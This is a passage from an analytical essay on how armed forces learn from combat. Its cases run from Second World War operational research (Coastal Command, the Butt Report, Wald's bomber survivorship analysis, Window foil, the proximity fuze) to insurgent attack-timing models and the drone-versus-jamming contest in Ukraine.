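Even a firm figure would not isolate the effect of the shallow setting, because other things changed at about the same time. In April 1942 Coastal Command received charges filled with Torpex, a more powerful explosive. The section had pressed for a better filling because the volume in which a charge would sink a U-boat grows with the cube of the deadly radius, so a radius 20 per cent larger gives 1.2³, or about 1.73, times the volume. Crews were also getting more practice and better aircraft. The shallow setting very probably still helped, since the old one could not sink a surfaced U-boat at all.

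The change also took a long time. A paper of December 1939 pointed out that many U-boats would be near the surface and that attacks on long-submerged ones would achieve little. Williams supplied the numbers in 1941, but Coastal Command had no pistol (the device that sets off the charge) that worked at 25 feet until July 1942. Historians disagree about the cause of the delay. Walton describes a long effort to persuade the Air Staff, the command's senior planners. The Air Ministry history maintains that the Air Staff already knew how important surfaced U-boats were, and that in 1941 the equipment could not set off a charge at less than 100 feet. According to Lancaster University's history, the setting was reduced to 50 feet by the end of that year, though fuse errors made the true depth about 65. If production was the main obstacle, more information from combat would not have removed it. The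 better explosive was also delayed, because the Admiralty controlled the supply and gave priority to torpedoes and the Navy's own anti-submarine weapons.

The U-boat case is stronger evidence for the value of combat than the Mark 14 is, because the Navy could have found the torpedo's faults on a range before the war. British testers could measure the radius of an explosion, but they could not have measured the share of U-boats caught near the surface, which depended on how well German lookouts watched the sky and how quickly their captains dived.

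### Changes that needed no new weapon

Some of Coastal Command's improvements involved little or no new equipment. The section's study of sightings up to May 1941 showed that nearly 40 per cent of U-boats were already diving when the aircrew first saw them, and a further 20 per cent had only a periscope above water. At least 60 per cent had therefore seen the aircraft first. Many of the aircraft had come with the black undersides of night bombers, which made them harder to see in searchlights. But over the Atlantic by day, U-boat lookouts usually saw them against bright cloud. The underside of an aircraft receives only light reflected from the sea, about a twentieth as strong as light from the sky, so even a perfectly white one looks dark, and a black one looks darker.

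In the spring of 1941, one of the command's groups had asked to paint the undersides of its aircraft light blue. The scientists encouraged such experiments, and by the end of the year anti-submarine aircraft had white undersides and sides. Walton reports that the paint raised by 20 per cent the rate at which aircrews caught U-boats still on the surface, although worse training of U-boat crews may have contributed. Unlike the new pistol, the paint could be introduced without waiting for a device to be designed and manufactured.

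Aiming improved after the command began to photograph its attacks. In late 1942 the Air Staff wanted a larger bomb, while the scientists preferred many small ones and thought poor aim was the more urgent problem. Photographs showed that the aim was even worse than the scientists had estimated. Crews believed they missed by about 20 yards along the line of flight and 10 yards to the side, but the true errors were 50 to 60 yards along the line and about half that to the side. The charges also tended to fall about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because training had stressed allowing for the U-boat's forward movement and crews allowed too much.

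Aircraft dropped their depth charges in a row, called a stick. Once the scientists knew the real errors, they calculated that increasing the gap between charges from 36 to 100 feet would raise the share of attacks that sank a U-boat from 19 to 26 per cent. Coastal Command accepted this in March 1943 and made it doctrine by issuing the scientists' report as a tactical memorandum. It also issued a written instruction on searching, which covered how high to patrol in different amounts of cloud and how to use the cloud to hide.

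Combat records can correct a theory that tests appear to confirm, as they did with airborne radar. In theory, the range at which an aircraft's radar could detect a U-boat grew with the square root of the aircraft's height, so flying four times as high would double it. Trials seemed to confirm this, and the Air Staff told crews to fly high. Some squadrons objected that at greater heights the echoes from the waves spread over the screen and hid the U-boat. The section compared results from operations and found that, with the radar then in use, crews gained little or nothing by searching from above 2,000 feet. The laboratory that had developed the theory and the command's own signals staff disputed this for months.

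Records of real attacks helped the command correct its scientific advisers as well as its crews. The scientists promoted a low-level bombsight that failed, and they were pessimistic about a later one that became the only successful visual sight for low-level attacks. Crews who judged the moment of release by eye ended up sinking more U-boats than those who used a sight.

German forces fought in the same battles but, according to the Air Ministry history, had no equivalent of operational research. Walton adds that Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, did not turn to scientists for ways to improve them until the summer of 1943, when Germany was already losing the campaign. The two sides differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of operational research, and Britain was also reading many German signals. Still, the comparison counts against the idea that combat experience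 produces improvement by itself. In the United States, the OSRD, the government's wartime research office, formed a group of analysts for the Navy's antisubmarine forces. *Antisubmarine Warfare in World War II* (Sternhell and Thorndike, 1946) describes the group's work, which included studying battle reports, writing new tactics and keeping the fleets in touch with the laboratories.

### What the bomber crews did not know

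Bomber Command, which attacked Germany, had much more trouble with the first step, recording what had happened. Its crews flew at night and found their way mainly by calculating their position from speed, direction and time. Their own reports were the only evidence that they had bombed the target. In 1941 the RAF was fitting bombers with cameras that took a picture when the bombs fell. Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had the civil servant David Bensusan-Butt compare 633 of these pictures, from raids in June and July, with the crews' claims.

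The Butt Report, which circulated in August 1941, concluded that only one in three aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it. The proportion was two in three over the French ports, one in four over Germany and one in ten over the Ruhr, a hazy, heavily defended industrial region. It was two in five under a full moon and one in fifteen under a new moon. These figures left out aircraft that had not claimed to attack, so the success rate for all the aircraft that set out was even lower.

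By then Britain had been bombing Germany for more than a year. The crews had gained much experience, but most had no way to learn that they were in the wrong place. A navigator who bombed a field ten miles from Essen saw fires below and reported a successful attack, and the next crew learned to do the same. More raids would not have corrected the error, because every crew reported from the same limited view. The photographs were useful because they did not depend on what the crew believed.

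Once the command accepted that navigation was poor, its operational research section could look for the reason. The section studied navigators' logs from 178 flights made in 1941 and found that on 61 per cent of them the navigator had never established the aircraft's position by landmarks, stars or radio. In March 1942 the command began to use Gee, a system that let navigators work out their position from radio pulses sent from Britain. The section found that, between the seven months before Gee's introduction and the five months after, the share of aircraft that reached the target area rose from 33 to 44 per cent for German coastal towns and from 23 to 29 per cent for most inland ones. However, these targets were largely beyond Gee's range, and crews could use it for only part of the journey.

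Gee was already in an experimental stage when photographs and logs from combat showed that Bomber Command badly needed something like it. They later showed where it fell short. The command's scientists then found a better use for another device, Oboe, which could guide bombers very accurately but only a few at a time. Its developers had meant it for precise attacks on small targets, but the scientists proposed that the few aircraft with Oboe mark targets for all the others. They estimated that raids led this way in the first half of 1943 were at least three times as effective as those the specialist target-finding force had led without Oboe.

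Butt's finding could justify either improving accuracy or choosing targets for which accuracy mattered less, and Bomber Command did both. Senior officers first disputed his statistics and commissioned another study, which extrapolated from the damage German bombs had done to British cities and concluded that 4,000 bombers could destroy 43 German towns. In early 1942 the government adopted the bombing of whole urban areas, which suited a force that could not reliably find a factory.

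### The aircraft that did not return

Photographs can correct what crews report, but when an aircraft is destroyed, its photographs and crew are usually lost too. The mathematician Abraham Wald studied this problem for the Statistical Research Group, a team at Columbia University that worked for the American military. In the popular story, officers wanted to armour the fuselage, where returning bombers had most of their bullet holes, but Wald told them to armour the engines because aircraft hit there had not come back.

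In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman found that Wald's surviving papers contain no advice about armour and that much of the story is plausible reconstruction, but in a postscript he accepts that its core is sound. W. Allen Wallis, who worked with Wald, later wrote that the military had been inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits, and that Wald's methods corrected for the aircraft that did not return.

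The mathematics appears in wartime memoranda that the Center for Naval Analyses later published as Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980). In one invented example, 400 aircraft set out and 359 return. Of those, 240 have no hits, 68 have one, 29 have two, 12 have three and 10 have four. Suppose that an aircraft survives each hit with the same probability, q, and that enemy hits cause all the losses. If 68 aircraft came back with one hit, then about 68/q must have received exactly one, counting those that went down. Similarly, about 29/q² received two. Since 240 of the 400 were never hit, the other 160 must all have received at least one hit, so

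68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is approximately q = 0.85, so each hit has about a 15 per cent chance of bringing the aircraft down. Wald obtained this figure without examining any wrecks.

To compare parts of the aircraft, Wald needed to know where bullets strike before any aircraft are lost. The example assumes that they strike each part in proportion to its area. The engines make up 26.9 per cent of the area but have only 19.3 per cent of the holes on returning aircraft, so some of the aircraft hit there must be missing. The chance of surviving a hit on a given part is

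q × (the part's share of holes on returning aircraft) / (its share of all hits)

| Part | Share of area | Holes on returning aircraft | Share of holes | Chance that one hit brings the aircraft down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engines | 26.9% | 39 | 19.3% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 34.6% | 78 | 38.6% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15.4% | 31 | 15.4% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23.1% | 54 | 26.7% | 2% |

The fuselage has twice as many holes as the engines, but a hit on an engine is about eight times as dangerous. An engineer who decided where to add armour by counting holes alone would put it in the wrong place.

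The method depends on an assumption about where bullets strike, and Wald proved that nobody can check this assumption from the returning aircraft alone. If none of them had holes in the engines, it could be because no bullet hit an engine or because every such hit brought the aircraft down. To check it, Wald suggested using what was known about how the enemy's guns scatter their fire, or firing dummy bullets at an aircraft and recording where they hit. Without a test or some knowledge of the enemy's guns, an analyst couldn't use combat data to work out where the missing aircraft had been hit.

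### Can a force innovate in the middle of a war?

Most of the British improvements were adaptations. Coastal Command hunted submarines from the air throughout 1939 to 1943, but became far better at it. Stephen Rosen (1994), in *Winning the Next War*, argues that larger innovations, which change how a force fights and what its main tasks are, come more easily in peacetime. In Rosen's account, senior officers who favour a new way of fighting protect the people working on it and create career paths to high command for them. This may take decades, which is longer than most wars last.

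A war produces far more information than peacetime exercises, but Rosen thinks a force can learn quickly from it only when it already knows what to measure. A force trying to do a familiar task better already has a measure of success and can compare results. If it has to take on a new task, its old measures may be irrelevant or misleading. It must first decide which results would show that it is winning, then start to collect them, and only then reorganise around what it learns.

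The British cases fit this part of the theory quite well. Coastal Command could count U-boats sunk and ships lost, and everyone agreed that both mattered. When British and American officers disagreed about whether aircraft should stay close to a convoy or search farther out, the section could compare the two methods by both measures. It found that the wider British patrols produced 40 per cent more attacks than close escort and left the convoys just as safe. Bomber Command had no comparable measure. Butt could show that bombs were missing their targets, but not how much an accurate raid would weaken Germany. British scientists and officials argued bitterly about that in 1942.

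Mykyta Zhuiko, a Ukrainian colonel whose 2026 article in Small Wars Journal asks whether Rosen was wrong, believes that Ukraine has broken the pattern. At the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukrainian units used commercial drones to make up for their smaller numbers, which Zhuiko classes as adaptation. Within about two years drones had become central to how the army fought, and in February 2024 Ukraine created the Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of its armed forces. Much of the change began with small units and volunteers. Robert Brovdi's unit, for example, proved its methods at the front, attracted money and became a model for the new branch. Zhuiko thinks senior leaders still mattered, but mostly by combining and spreading other people's ideas.

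Rosen plainly thinks major innovation is possible in war, since a third of the book's main parts is about it, so Ukraine's experience doesn't refute the theory. It does count against the claim that such a change takes decades. Ukraine's new branch with its own commanders is a large change in organisation, and the use of drones for reconnaissance, strikes and attacks on ships has altered the army's main tasks. The fighting changed before the government created the branch, which answers the objection that a government can create one by decree before its forces have really changed.

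Ukraine is weaker evidence against Rosen's explanation of why wartime innovation is hard. A drone with a camera often records whether it found its target and what happened when it struck. Ukraine's soldiers therefore had a quick and easy way to measure success from the beginning, unlike the bomber crews of 1941. They could also buy a new version of a drone in weeks, because companies had already developed most of the parts for civilian customers in peacetime. Zhuiko concludes that Rosen's model is incomplete because it describes the limits of slower, industrial-era armed forces.

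That verdict is fair for small drones, but Zhuiko goes too far in concluding that the old limits no longer apply. Submarines and fighter aircraft still take many years to design and build, and their crews take years to train. Even if a navy learned on the first day of a war that it needed a different kind of submarine, it might not receive one before the war ended. Ukraine shows that a force can innovate during a war when the equipment is cheap, the results are easy to see and the industry can change its products quickly. Rosen's theory remains plausible where those conditions are missing.

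### Ukraine's feedback loop today

Ukraine has shortened several of the steps that delayed the British depth charge. The drone company Skeyton regularly sends engineers and senior decision-makers to visit troops, according to the Modern War Institute article on front-line workshops. The defence ministry has also placed mobile workshops in battalions, where engineers repair and alter drones and tell the manufacturers what to change in the next version. A Ukrainian special operations commander quoted in the article said that no product "was 100% combat-ready" when the army bought it, so soldiers and engineers finished the work together in the trenches.

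Ukraine also opened its centralised, state-owned system of military research and procurement to private firms, and contracted 58 of them to build drones. Brigades can choose their own tactical equipment through an online marketplace run by Brave1, the government's defence technology programme. A brigade that finds one drone better than another can order more of it, whereas in 1941 Coastal Command's scientists had to persuade the Air Staff and then wait for the Admiralty to allocate explosives. But according to the Modern War Institute article, the Ukrainian arrangement wastes some resources and makes equipment less standard. If every brigade buys different models, the army needs more kinds of spare parts and training, and a lesson from one unit may not apply to another.

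Ukraine also ties supply to recorded strikes. Units submit video of their attacks, officials verify it, and each confirmed strike earns points that the unit can spend on equipment through Brave1. This gives soldiers a strong reason to record what happened, and verification guards against the kind of mistaken claim that Butt uncovered. The system also moves equipment towards units that have shown they can use it, without waiting for a headquarters to choose between them.

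Any such system tends to distort behaviour, because officials award points for what they can see and count. A crew that spends the night watching a road may help the army more than one that destroys a truck, but have nothing to submit for points. A unit in a quiet sector earns little, even if it will soon face an attack. Two units that hit the same vehicle both have a reason to claim it. A unit that discovers a better method has less reason to share it with competitors. Officials can change the points for each type of target, but they then have to decide how much each is worth to the war as a whole, which is the measurement problem Rosen describes.

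Points can also hide failures from engineers. Suppose a brigade flies one model of drone 100 times and makes 30 confirmed strikes, and flies another 40 times and makes 20. The first model earns more points, but it succeeds on 30 per cent of its flights, compared with 50 per cent for the second. An engineer who saw only videos of the 50 strikes could not calculate either rate or learn why the other 90 flights failed. Like Wald's missing bombers, the failed flights are left out of the evidence, but the drones' operators usually survive and can tell a visiting engineer what went wrong.

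## The enemy's countermeasures and the speed of adaptation

When a force uses a weapon, its enemy also learns about it, since the enemy sees its effects, can listen to any radio signals it gives off, and may recover wreckage. Britain began using Oboe, the radio system that guided its target-marking bombers, in December 1942, and for a year German attempts to jam it achieved little. In January 1944 the Germans brought down an aircraft carrying it. Within a week they were jamming its signals, and the hit rate of Oboe bombing fell from 90 per cent to less than 25 per cent, according to *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, an essay by the RAF officer O'Dell. The British had expected this and had versions on other wavelengths ready. They kept transmitting the old signal as a decoy, which deceived the Germans for more than six months.

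An adaptation cycle is the time from the appearance of a new weapon or tactic to an effective countermeasure. Equipment changes quickly when cycles are short, but the changes may not produce progress. Suppose one side fits its drones with a new radio every three months, and the other side always has a jammer for it three months later. After two years the radios are in their eighth version, but the drones may reach their targets no more often than at the start. The new radios were still worth having, because a force that kept the first one would now lose nearly every drone. But a change brings lasting progress only if it keeps some of its value after the enemy has countered it.

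### The foil that both sides held back

Radar finds aircraft by sending out radio pulses and timing the echoes. A strip of metal foil half as long as the radar's wavelength returns a strong echo for its size, so a bundle of strips drifting through the air can look like a bomber. The British called this foil Window and the Germans called it Düppel. By about 1942 both had it, but neither was using it. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Packet containing sheets of uncut radar-jamming foil ("window")* says neither side was sure the other knew of the technique. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* says both countries feared the enemy would copy the foil and drop it in its own raids.

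The foil had to match the wavelength of the enemy's radar. Smithsonian Magazine's *Fred Whipple Figured Out How to Hide Airplanes From Enemy Radar* (2023) reports that German and Japanese wavelengths were so different that Whipple, who developed the American version of the foil, had to design a separate product for each. Britain could learn the German wavelengths without dropping any foil, partly by listening to German signals and partly by luck. In May 1943 a German crew defected to Scotland in a night fighter with its radar intact, and British examiners confirmed that strips meant for German ground radars would also confuse the fighters' radars.

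Germany's night defences then depended on those ground radars. The defenders had divided the approaches into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box, one radar followed a bomber and another followed a fighter, while a controller on the ground directed the fighter by radio until its crew could see the bomber. On the night of 24 July 1943, 746 British bombers on their way to Hamburg dropped 92 million strips of foil, which produced echoes like those of 11,000 aircraft. The British lost only 1.5 per cent of the bombers. The historian Alfred Price, quoted by the Science Museum Group, estimated that the foil saved about 35 aircraft, assuming normal losses of 6 per cent on a Hamburg raid.

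The effect started to fade within days. O'Dell gives these loss rates:

| Raid or period | Bombers lost |
|---|---|
| Hamburg, July 1942, in similar weather and without Window | 7.2% |
| Hamburg, 24 July 1943, first use of Window | 1.5% |
| The next three Hamburg raids, all within ten days | 2.2%, 3.6%, 4.1% |
| Peenemünde, 17 August 1943 | 7% |
| Raids on Germany, November 1943 | 4.1% |
| Raids on Germany, December 1943 | 4.4% |
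| Raids on Germany, January 1944 | 6.3% |
| Leipzig, 19 February 1944 | 9.5% |
| Nuremberg, 30 March 1944 | 11.9% |

Small differences in these rates mattered a great deal to crews, who normally flew 30 operations in a tour. At a loss rate of 1.5 per cent, the chance of surviving all 30 is about 64 per cent (0.985³⁰). At 6.3 per cent, the chance is about 14 per cent.

Germany first responded by changing how it directed its fighters. The foil hid individual bombers but showed where the bomber stream was going, so controllers stopped guiding each fighter to one bomber and broadcast a running commentary on the stream's position. Fighters could then fly into the stream and search by eye. The Luftwaffe also sent single-engined day fighters to hunt over the burning target, a method called Wild Boar. This worked in clear summer weather, but the Luftwaffe lost many aircraft in landing accidents because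 the fighters lacked instruments for flying blind. Its successor, Tame Boar, used twin-engined night fighters along the bombers' entire route. In its first large trial, at Peenemünde, the British lost 7 per cent of their force, though bright moonlight also helped the fighters. Later in 1943 Germany replaced Josef Kammhuber, the officer who had built the system of boxes.

The British then broadcast engine noise over the commentary, and German speakers in England gave the fighters false orders. When the Germans resorted to sending instructions through a forces' music station, playing waltzes to signal Munich and jazz to signal Berlin, the British jammed the station.

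New German equipment took longer. By early 1944 most night fighters carried a radar, the SN-2, on frequencies that Window did not affect. Others had receivers that homed on the bombers' own transmissions, including those from H2S, the radar that showed navigators the ground below. German engineers had rebuilt an H2S set from wreckage, and British crews helped the Germans by leaving their sets on for the whole flight. The RAF did not know about any of these devices. Between November 1943 and March 1944 it lost 1,047 bombers. In the last raid of that winter, on Nuremberg, Bomber Command lost 95 of 795 aircraft, its heaviest loss in any raid of the war.

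Countermeasures explain only part of the rise in losses. Half of the major raids that winter went to Berlin, which kept crews over Germany much longer than a flight to Hamburg. At Nuremberg the night was clear, the bombers left visible trails, and the Germans ignored a diversion meant to draw the fighters away. Losses could still be very low when diversions succeeded, as at Essen four nights earlier, where 1.3 per cent of the bombers were lost.

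Window also still confused the radars that aimed Germany's guns and searchlights, which had no equivalent of the SN-2. On 24 March 1944, very strong winds scattered the foil, and the RAF lost 72 aircraft. It attributed 50 of them to radar-guided guns, although fighters caused most of the losses on most nights that winter. The winds had scattered the bombers too, so the foil's absence was not the only difference. Still, this is good evidence that Window went on protecting bombers from guns long after the fighters had found a way around it. Aircraft and warships have carried such foil, now called chaff, ever since, and the Kyiv Independent describes a modern form of it as a tool for today's drone war.

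### What holding back did to research

Britain continued its research on Window, foil dropped to confuse radar, while it held off using it. British engineers modified their own radars so that foil would affect them less, and Churchill approved the first use only once they had done so. The precaution was sensible, because by early 1944 German bombers were dropping foil over London. But from August to December 1942 Bomber Command was losing 4.5 per cent of its aircraft on an average raid, and some of those crews might have lived if it had started dropping foil a year earlier.

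The restraint may have gone further in Germany. O'Dell reports that German foil tests in 1942 so alarmed Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, that he forbade further experiments, even on countermeasures, in case the secret reached Britain. But a wartime timetable summarised in *Düppel considerations*, a page on the history of German radar, makes a complete ban hard to believe. It lists a conference on countering the foil in January 1942, a call from the air ministry for immediate action that October, and an order to a senior scientist in December to start work on countermeasures. In January 1943 a test station recommended a method for distinguishing moving aircraft from drifting foil by the change in frequency of their echoes. Either Göring's ban was short, or officials found ways around it.

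Even so, the defenders of Hamburg had no effective countermeasure in July. On 10 August, 17 days after the first raid, engineers demonstrated a device based on the method from January. Most of the work must have come earlier, since they could hardly have invented and built it in that time. They learned little about foil from the raids that their own tests had not already shown, but the raids gave urgency to a project that had moved slowly for months. At least for this device, the evidence counts against premise 2, the claim that combat information speeds improvement beyond what wartime urgency does.

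The case also bears on the stronger version of premise 1, that battle reveals what no test could have. Both countries foresaw the foil, and Britain prepared for it by testing its own foil against its own radars, but Britain did not foresee how the Germans would respond. Scientists can test a known trick against known equipment, but the response depends on enemies who have not yet thought of it. Oboe shows that staff can sometimes plan for a response, though jamming is a fairly obvious response to a radio beam. Few people would have guessed that the Germans would use the cloud of foil to find the bombers inside it.

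### A fuze that the enemy could not recover

The Americans tried a compromise with the proximity fuze, a small radio set in the nose of a shell that explodes the shell near its target. Until then, gunners shooting at aircraft had to guess how many seconds the shell would take to arrive and set a clockwork fuze for that time. On average they fired about 2,400 shells for each aircraft they shot down, according to Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy*. Some American air force generals, including their chief, Henry Arnold, advised against pursuing the new fuze because they feared the enemy would copy or jam it.

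The US government developed the proximity fuze but at first let only the Navy use it, because the enemy was unlikely to recover a shell that missed and fell into the sea. In January 1943, the cruiser Helena became the first ship to shoot down an aircraft with it. The fuze later helped defend England against flying bombs, where unexploded shells landed on friendly soil. Commanders did not receive permission to fire it at land targets in continental Europe until October 1944, and they first did so that December, in the Battle of the Bulge. German troops collected fragments there, but the war ended before their engineers could work out how the fuze was made.

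The proximity fuze worked well at sea from the beginning. In 1943 a quarter of the shells that the Navy's five-inch guns fired at aircraft had proximity fuzes, and these accounted for 51 per cent of the aircraft shot down. A shell with the new fuze was therefore about three times as effective as one with the old fuze (51/25 compared with 49/75). By the end of the war it was six times as effective.

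The fuze therefore improved a great deal while its users kept it away from most battlefields. The comparison with the old shells makes this more convincing, because better radar or more practised gunners would have helped those shells too. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from combat. Invention & Technology credits changes to the fuze without explaining what prompted them, and engineers could reproduce the hardest problems on a test range. For example, the parts had to survive being shot from a gun, so engineers fired tubes from artillery pieces and spun them in centrifuges until they stopped breaking. Range tests also prepared the version for use on land. Army staff laid boards on the ground, exploded shells above them and studied the marks to find the best height for a burst. The land version had no combat record before the Bulge, and it worked well there.

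Partial use was enough for this weapon. The fuze's users at sea could learn how the parts shared by both versions performed in battle, so the restriction did not cut off combat information in the way that premise 4 requires. But the Navy was fortunate that no enemy learned to jam the fuze. If one had, designers would have needed evidence of how it performed against jamming, and partial use might have given them less of it than unrestricted use.

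### A formula for the pace of attacks

Histories like these do not give a general rate of adaptation. An attempt to find one came from a team led by the physicist Neil Johnson: Johnson, Carran and colleagues, in *Pattern in escalations in insurgent and terrorist activity*, an article that the journal Science published in 2011, studied the time between fatal attacks by insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq and by terrorist groups worldwide. The team's preprint, Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, sets out the reasoning for the two wars. It defines a fatal day as one on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier in a given province. If τ₁ is the number of days between the first two fatal days, the length of the nth interval is roughly

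τₙ = τ₁ × n^(−b)

where b measures how quickly the intervals shrink. Engineers use the same formula, called a progress curve, for the falling time a factory needs to make each new aircraft.

Suppose τ₁ is 100 days and b is 0.5. The tenth interval is 100 × 10^(−0.5), or 100 divided by the square root of 10, which is about 32 days. Other values of b give very different results:

| Interval | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
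|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| 4th | 100 days | 50 days | 25 days |
| 10th | 100 days | 32 days | 10 days |
| 25th | 100 days | 20 days | 4 days |

In the provinces with enough data, b was scattered around 0.5. Johnson and colleagues explain this with the Red Queen in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. The insurgents are the Red Queen, and the army is a Blue King who tries to keep level with her as she gains ground with new tricks and loses it to countermeasures. If her lead rises or falls by one at random, like a score kept by tossing a coin, its typical size after n tosses is the square root of n. The team assumes that the frequency of fatal days is proportional to the lead, so the interval between them varies inversely with the square root of n, which gives b = 0.5. The value would be 1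 if the army never responded and the lead grew steadily, or 0 if the army cancelled each advance at once.

The team also found that provinces with a longer first interval tended to have a larger b. The best-fitting line was b = 0.91 × log₁₀(τ₁) − 1.25. For a first interval of 100 days, this gives b = 0.57 and a tenth interval of about 27 days. The team used the line to predict later fatal days from the first two alone, with fair success in the provinces they show. Part of the pattern may be arithmetic, because if violence eventually reaches a similar pace in many provinces, one that began with a long quiet interval must have sped up more.

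The formula describes how often insurgents killed soldiers. It does not include weapons, tactics or countermeasures, and nobody measured the Red Queen's lead. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011), a political scientist's critique, points out that the data for Afghanistan include 440 fatal attacks with improvised bombs, while the coalition's own records for the same years count at least 21,000 such bombs, exploded or discovered. When soldiers find and disarm a bomb, a countermeasure has succeeded, but the curve shows this only as a longer wait for the next death. Johnson and colleagues left out non-fatal events because these happened almost every day and so produced no curve. That is a fair reason in a study of timing, but the exclusion removes most of the evidence about adaptation.

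A simpler explanation is that the groups grew. Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, examined 910 groups and found a similar acceleration. The median wait for the next attack was 124 days after a group's first attack, 35 days after its twelfth and 21 days after its twenty-fifth. They then simulated groups whose members never learn. Each cell takes the same time to prepare every attack, but attacks attract recruits, who form new cells. If each cell needs 100 days to prepare an attack, ten cells produce one every ten days on average. The simulated groups sped up much as the real ones did.

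Clauset and Gleditsch also found that attacks did not become deadlier as groups gained experience. A group's first deadly attack killed 6.7 people on average, while deadly attacks by groups that had already carried out more than 100 killed 5.1. If these groups were improving their weapons, better defences could have kept the number of deaths from rising. Clauset and Gleditsch's account is more plausible for terrorist groups in general, since they had data on the size of many groups and larger ones did attack more often. It is less clearly right for Afghanistan and Iraq, where neither team had a count of insurgents in each province.

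Johnson and colleagues have some evidence that countermeasures matter. According to Scientific American's *Terrorists Get Better with Practice*, they found that deaths from improvised bombs sped up less than deaths from other attacks, which they took as a sign that the army was adapting better to bombs. They may be right, but checking would require records of particular bombs and defences. The later *Quantitative patterns in drone wars* (2014) applies the same kind of curve to drone strikes against people with no air defences, who could do little more than travel less by vehicle. Since attacks can accelerate even when the other side has almost no countermeasures, a shrinking interval between attacks is poor evidence of a contest between weapons.

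### Drones and jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine allows a more direct approach, because observers can follow particular drones and the devices meant to stop them. Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study for the French institute Ifri based partly on interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, divide the development of drones near the front line into eight phases:

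| Phase | Period | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spring 2022 | Ukrainian units use small commercial drones to spot Russian columns beyond the horizon |
| 2 | To autumn 2022 | Russia jams them from trucks, and Ukraine strengthens their radio links |
| 3 | Early 2023 | First-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by live video, begin to strike targets |
| 4 | 2023 | Jammers shrink from heavy trucks to devices a soldier can carry |
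| 5 | 2024 | Drones appear that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable instead of by radio |
| 6 | 2024 | Heavy drones drop bombs and carry supplies |
| 7 | 2025 | Machine vision helps drones recognise and follow targets |
| 8 | From 2025 | Both sides work towards software that coordinates many drones and ground robots |

Only some of these phases are countermeasures. Phases 2, 4, 5 and 7 are part of the contest between drones and jammers. The FPV drone and the heavy bomber gave drones new uses, and the eighth phase is still mostly an ambition.

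Electronic warfare (jamming, deceiving or locating the enemy's radio, radar and navigation signals) made ordinary FPV drones much less dependable in 2023. Controlling the drone through a cable solves this completely, since there is no radio link for the enemy to jam or detect. But the cable makes the drone heavier, slower and harder to control. If the jammers disappeared, many pilots would have good reason to return to radio. Much of the cable's value therefore depends on what the enemy is doing, as with the radios in the imaginary contest above.

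Another answer to jamming is terminal guidance, in which machine-vision software steers the drone onto its target in the last part of the flight, when the pilot's signal is most likely to fail. Snake Island Institute's *Frontline Insights & Current Investment Gap in Defence Tech* (2025) dates the first successful combat trials to March 2024 and reports that by November the Ukrainian government had ordered 3,000 such drones. But in April 2025 the institute still considered the software unreliable in difficult terrain, and one drone commander doubted that it could steer a drone around trees to reach soldiers in a forest.

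Because jamming could not stop drones controlled by cable, defenders went back to physical means, including small interceptor drones that chase and destroy other drones. According to an article by Mick Ryan for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Russian forces studied videos of interceptions posted on social media, then flew their drones higher, repainted them to make them harder to see and equipped them to dodge. The videos gave Russian engineers part of the combat feedback that Ukrainian engineers were getting from their own crews. The Strategist's *Ever-faster weapon cycles* (2025) reports that Russia began mass-producing a reconnaissance drone that detects an approaching interceptor and manoeuvres away automatically.

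CEPA, a think tank in Washington, describes how Russian troops used fog to advance in late 2025, until Ukrainian units adopted new technology that removed the advantage. Russian gains peaked at around 27 square miles a day at the start of December and fell to four by the end of the month. Heavy Russian losses that month may have contributed as much to the slowdown as the technology did.

Kostiuk and colleagues estimate that drones caused under 10 per cent of casualties in 2022 and over 70 per cent by 2025, so countermeasures have not cancelled out the drones' advances. However, much of the rise came from the growth in the number of drones. Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones in 2022 and 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. An increase that large would have caused far more casualties even if each drone had become no better. Individual drones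 remained unreliable: the Snake Island Institute cites an estimate from early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The most lasting gains may be in what Ukraine built around the drones, such as factories and trained pilots, which stay useful after a particular radio becomes obsolete.

### How long is a cycle?

Estimates of the length of the adaptation cycle in Ukraine rarely come from measurement, though commentators often put it at a few weeks. The six-week figure can be traced to *Mass Precision Strike*, a 2024 paper from RUSI, a London defence institute, which concludes that a force must update its drones' software, sensors and radios every six to 12 weeks to keep them effective. This is advice on maintenance, and an enemy could take more or less time to develop a countermeasure. Matlack and Gill's *Teaching Humans in the Loop* gives six months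 as the time until a newly made drone becomes vulnerable. Both figures could be right, since a drone might need small updates every two months but face a serious new threat only twice a year.

Even with complete records, the measured speed of adaptation would depend on which events one counts as the start and the end. German engineers demonstrated a countermeasure to Window 17 days after the first Hamburg raid. New fighter tactics inflicted heavy losses after 24 days, and the SN-2 radar reached most night fighters after about six months. Anti-aircraft gunners still had no good countermeasure after eight months. The starting point is just as uncertain for fibre-optic drones. Ukraine experimented with them from 2022, but they became common only about two years later.

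Different parts of the same weapon also change at different speeds. A RUSI commentary distinguishes components with a short innovation cycle, such as batteries, sensors and jamming modules, from slower ones such as satellites. Combat feedback can greatly affect the faster components within one campaign, but a change to a satellite network may arrive after the fighting that prompted it has ended.

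### Inventing a countermeasure and making enough of it

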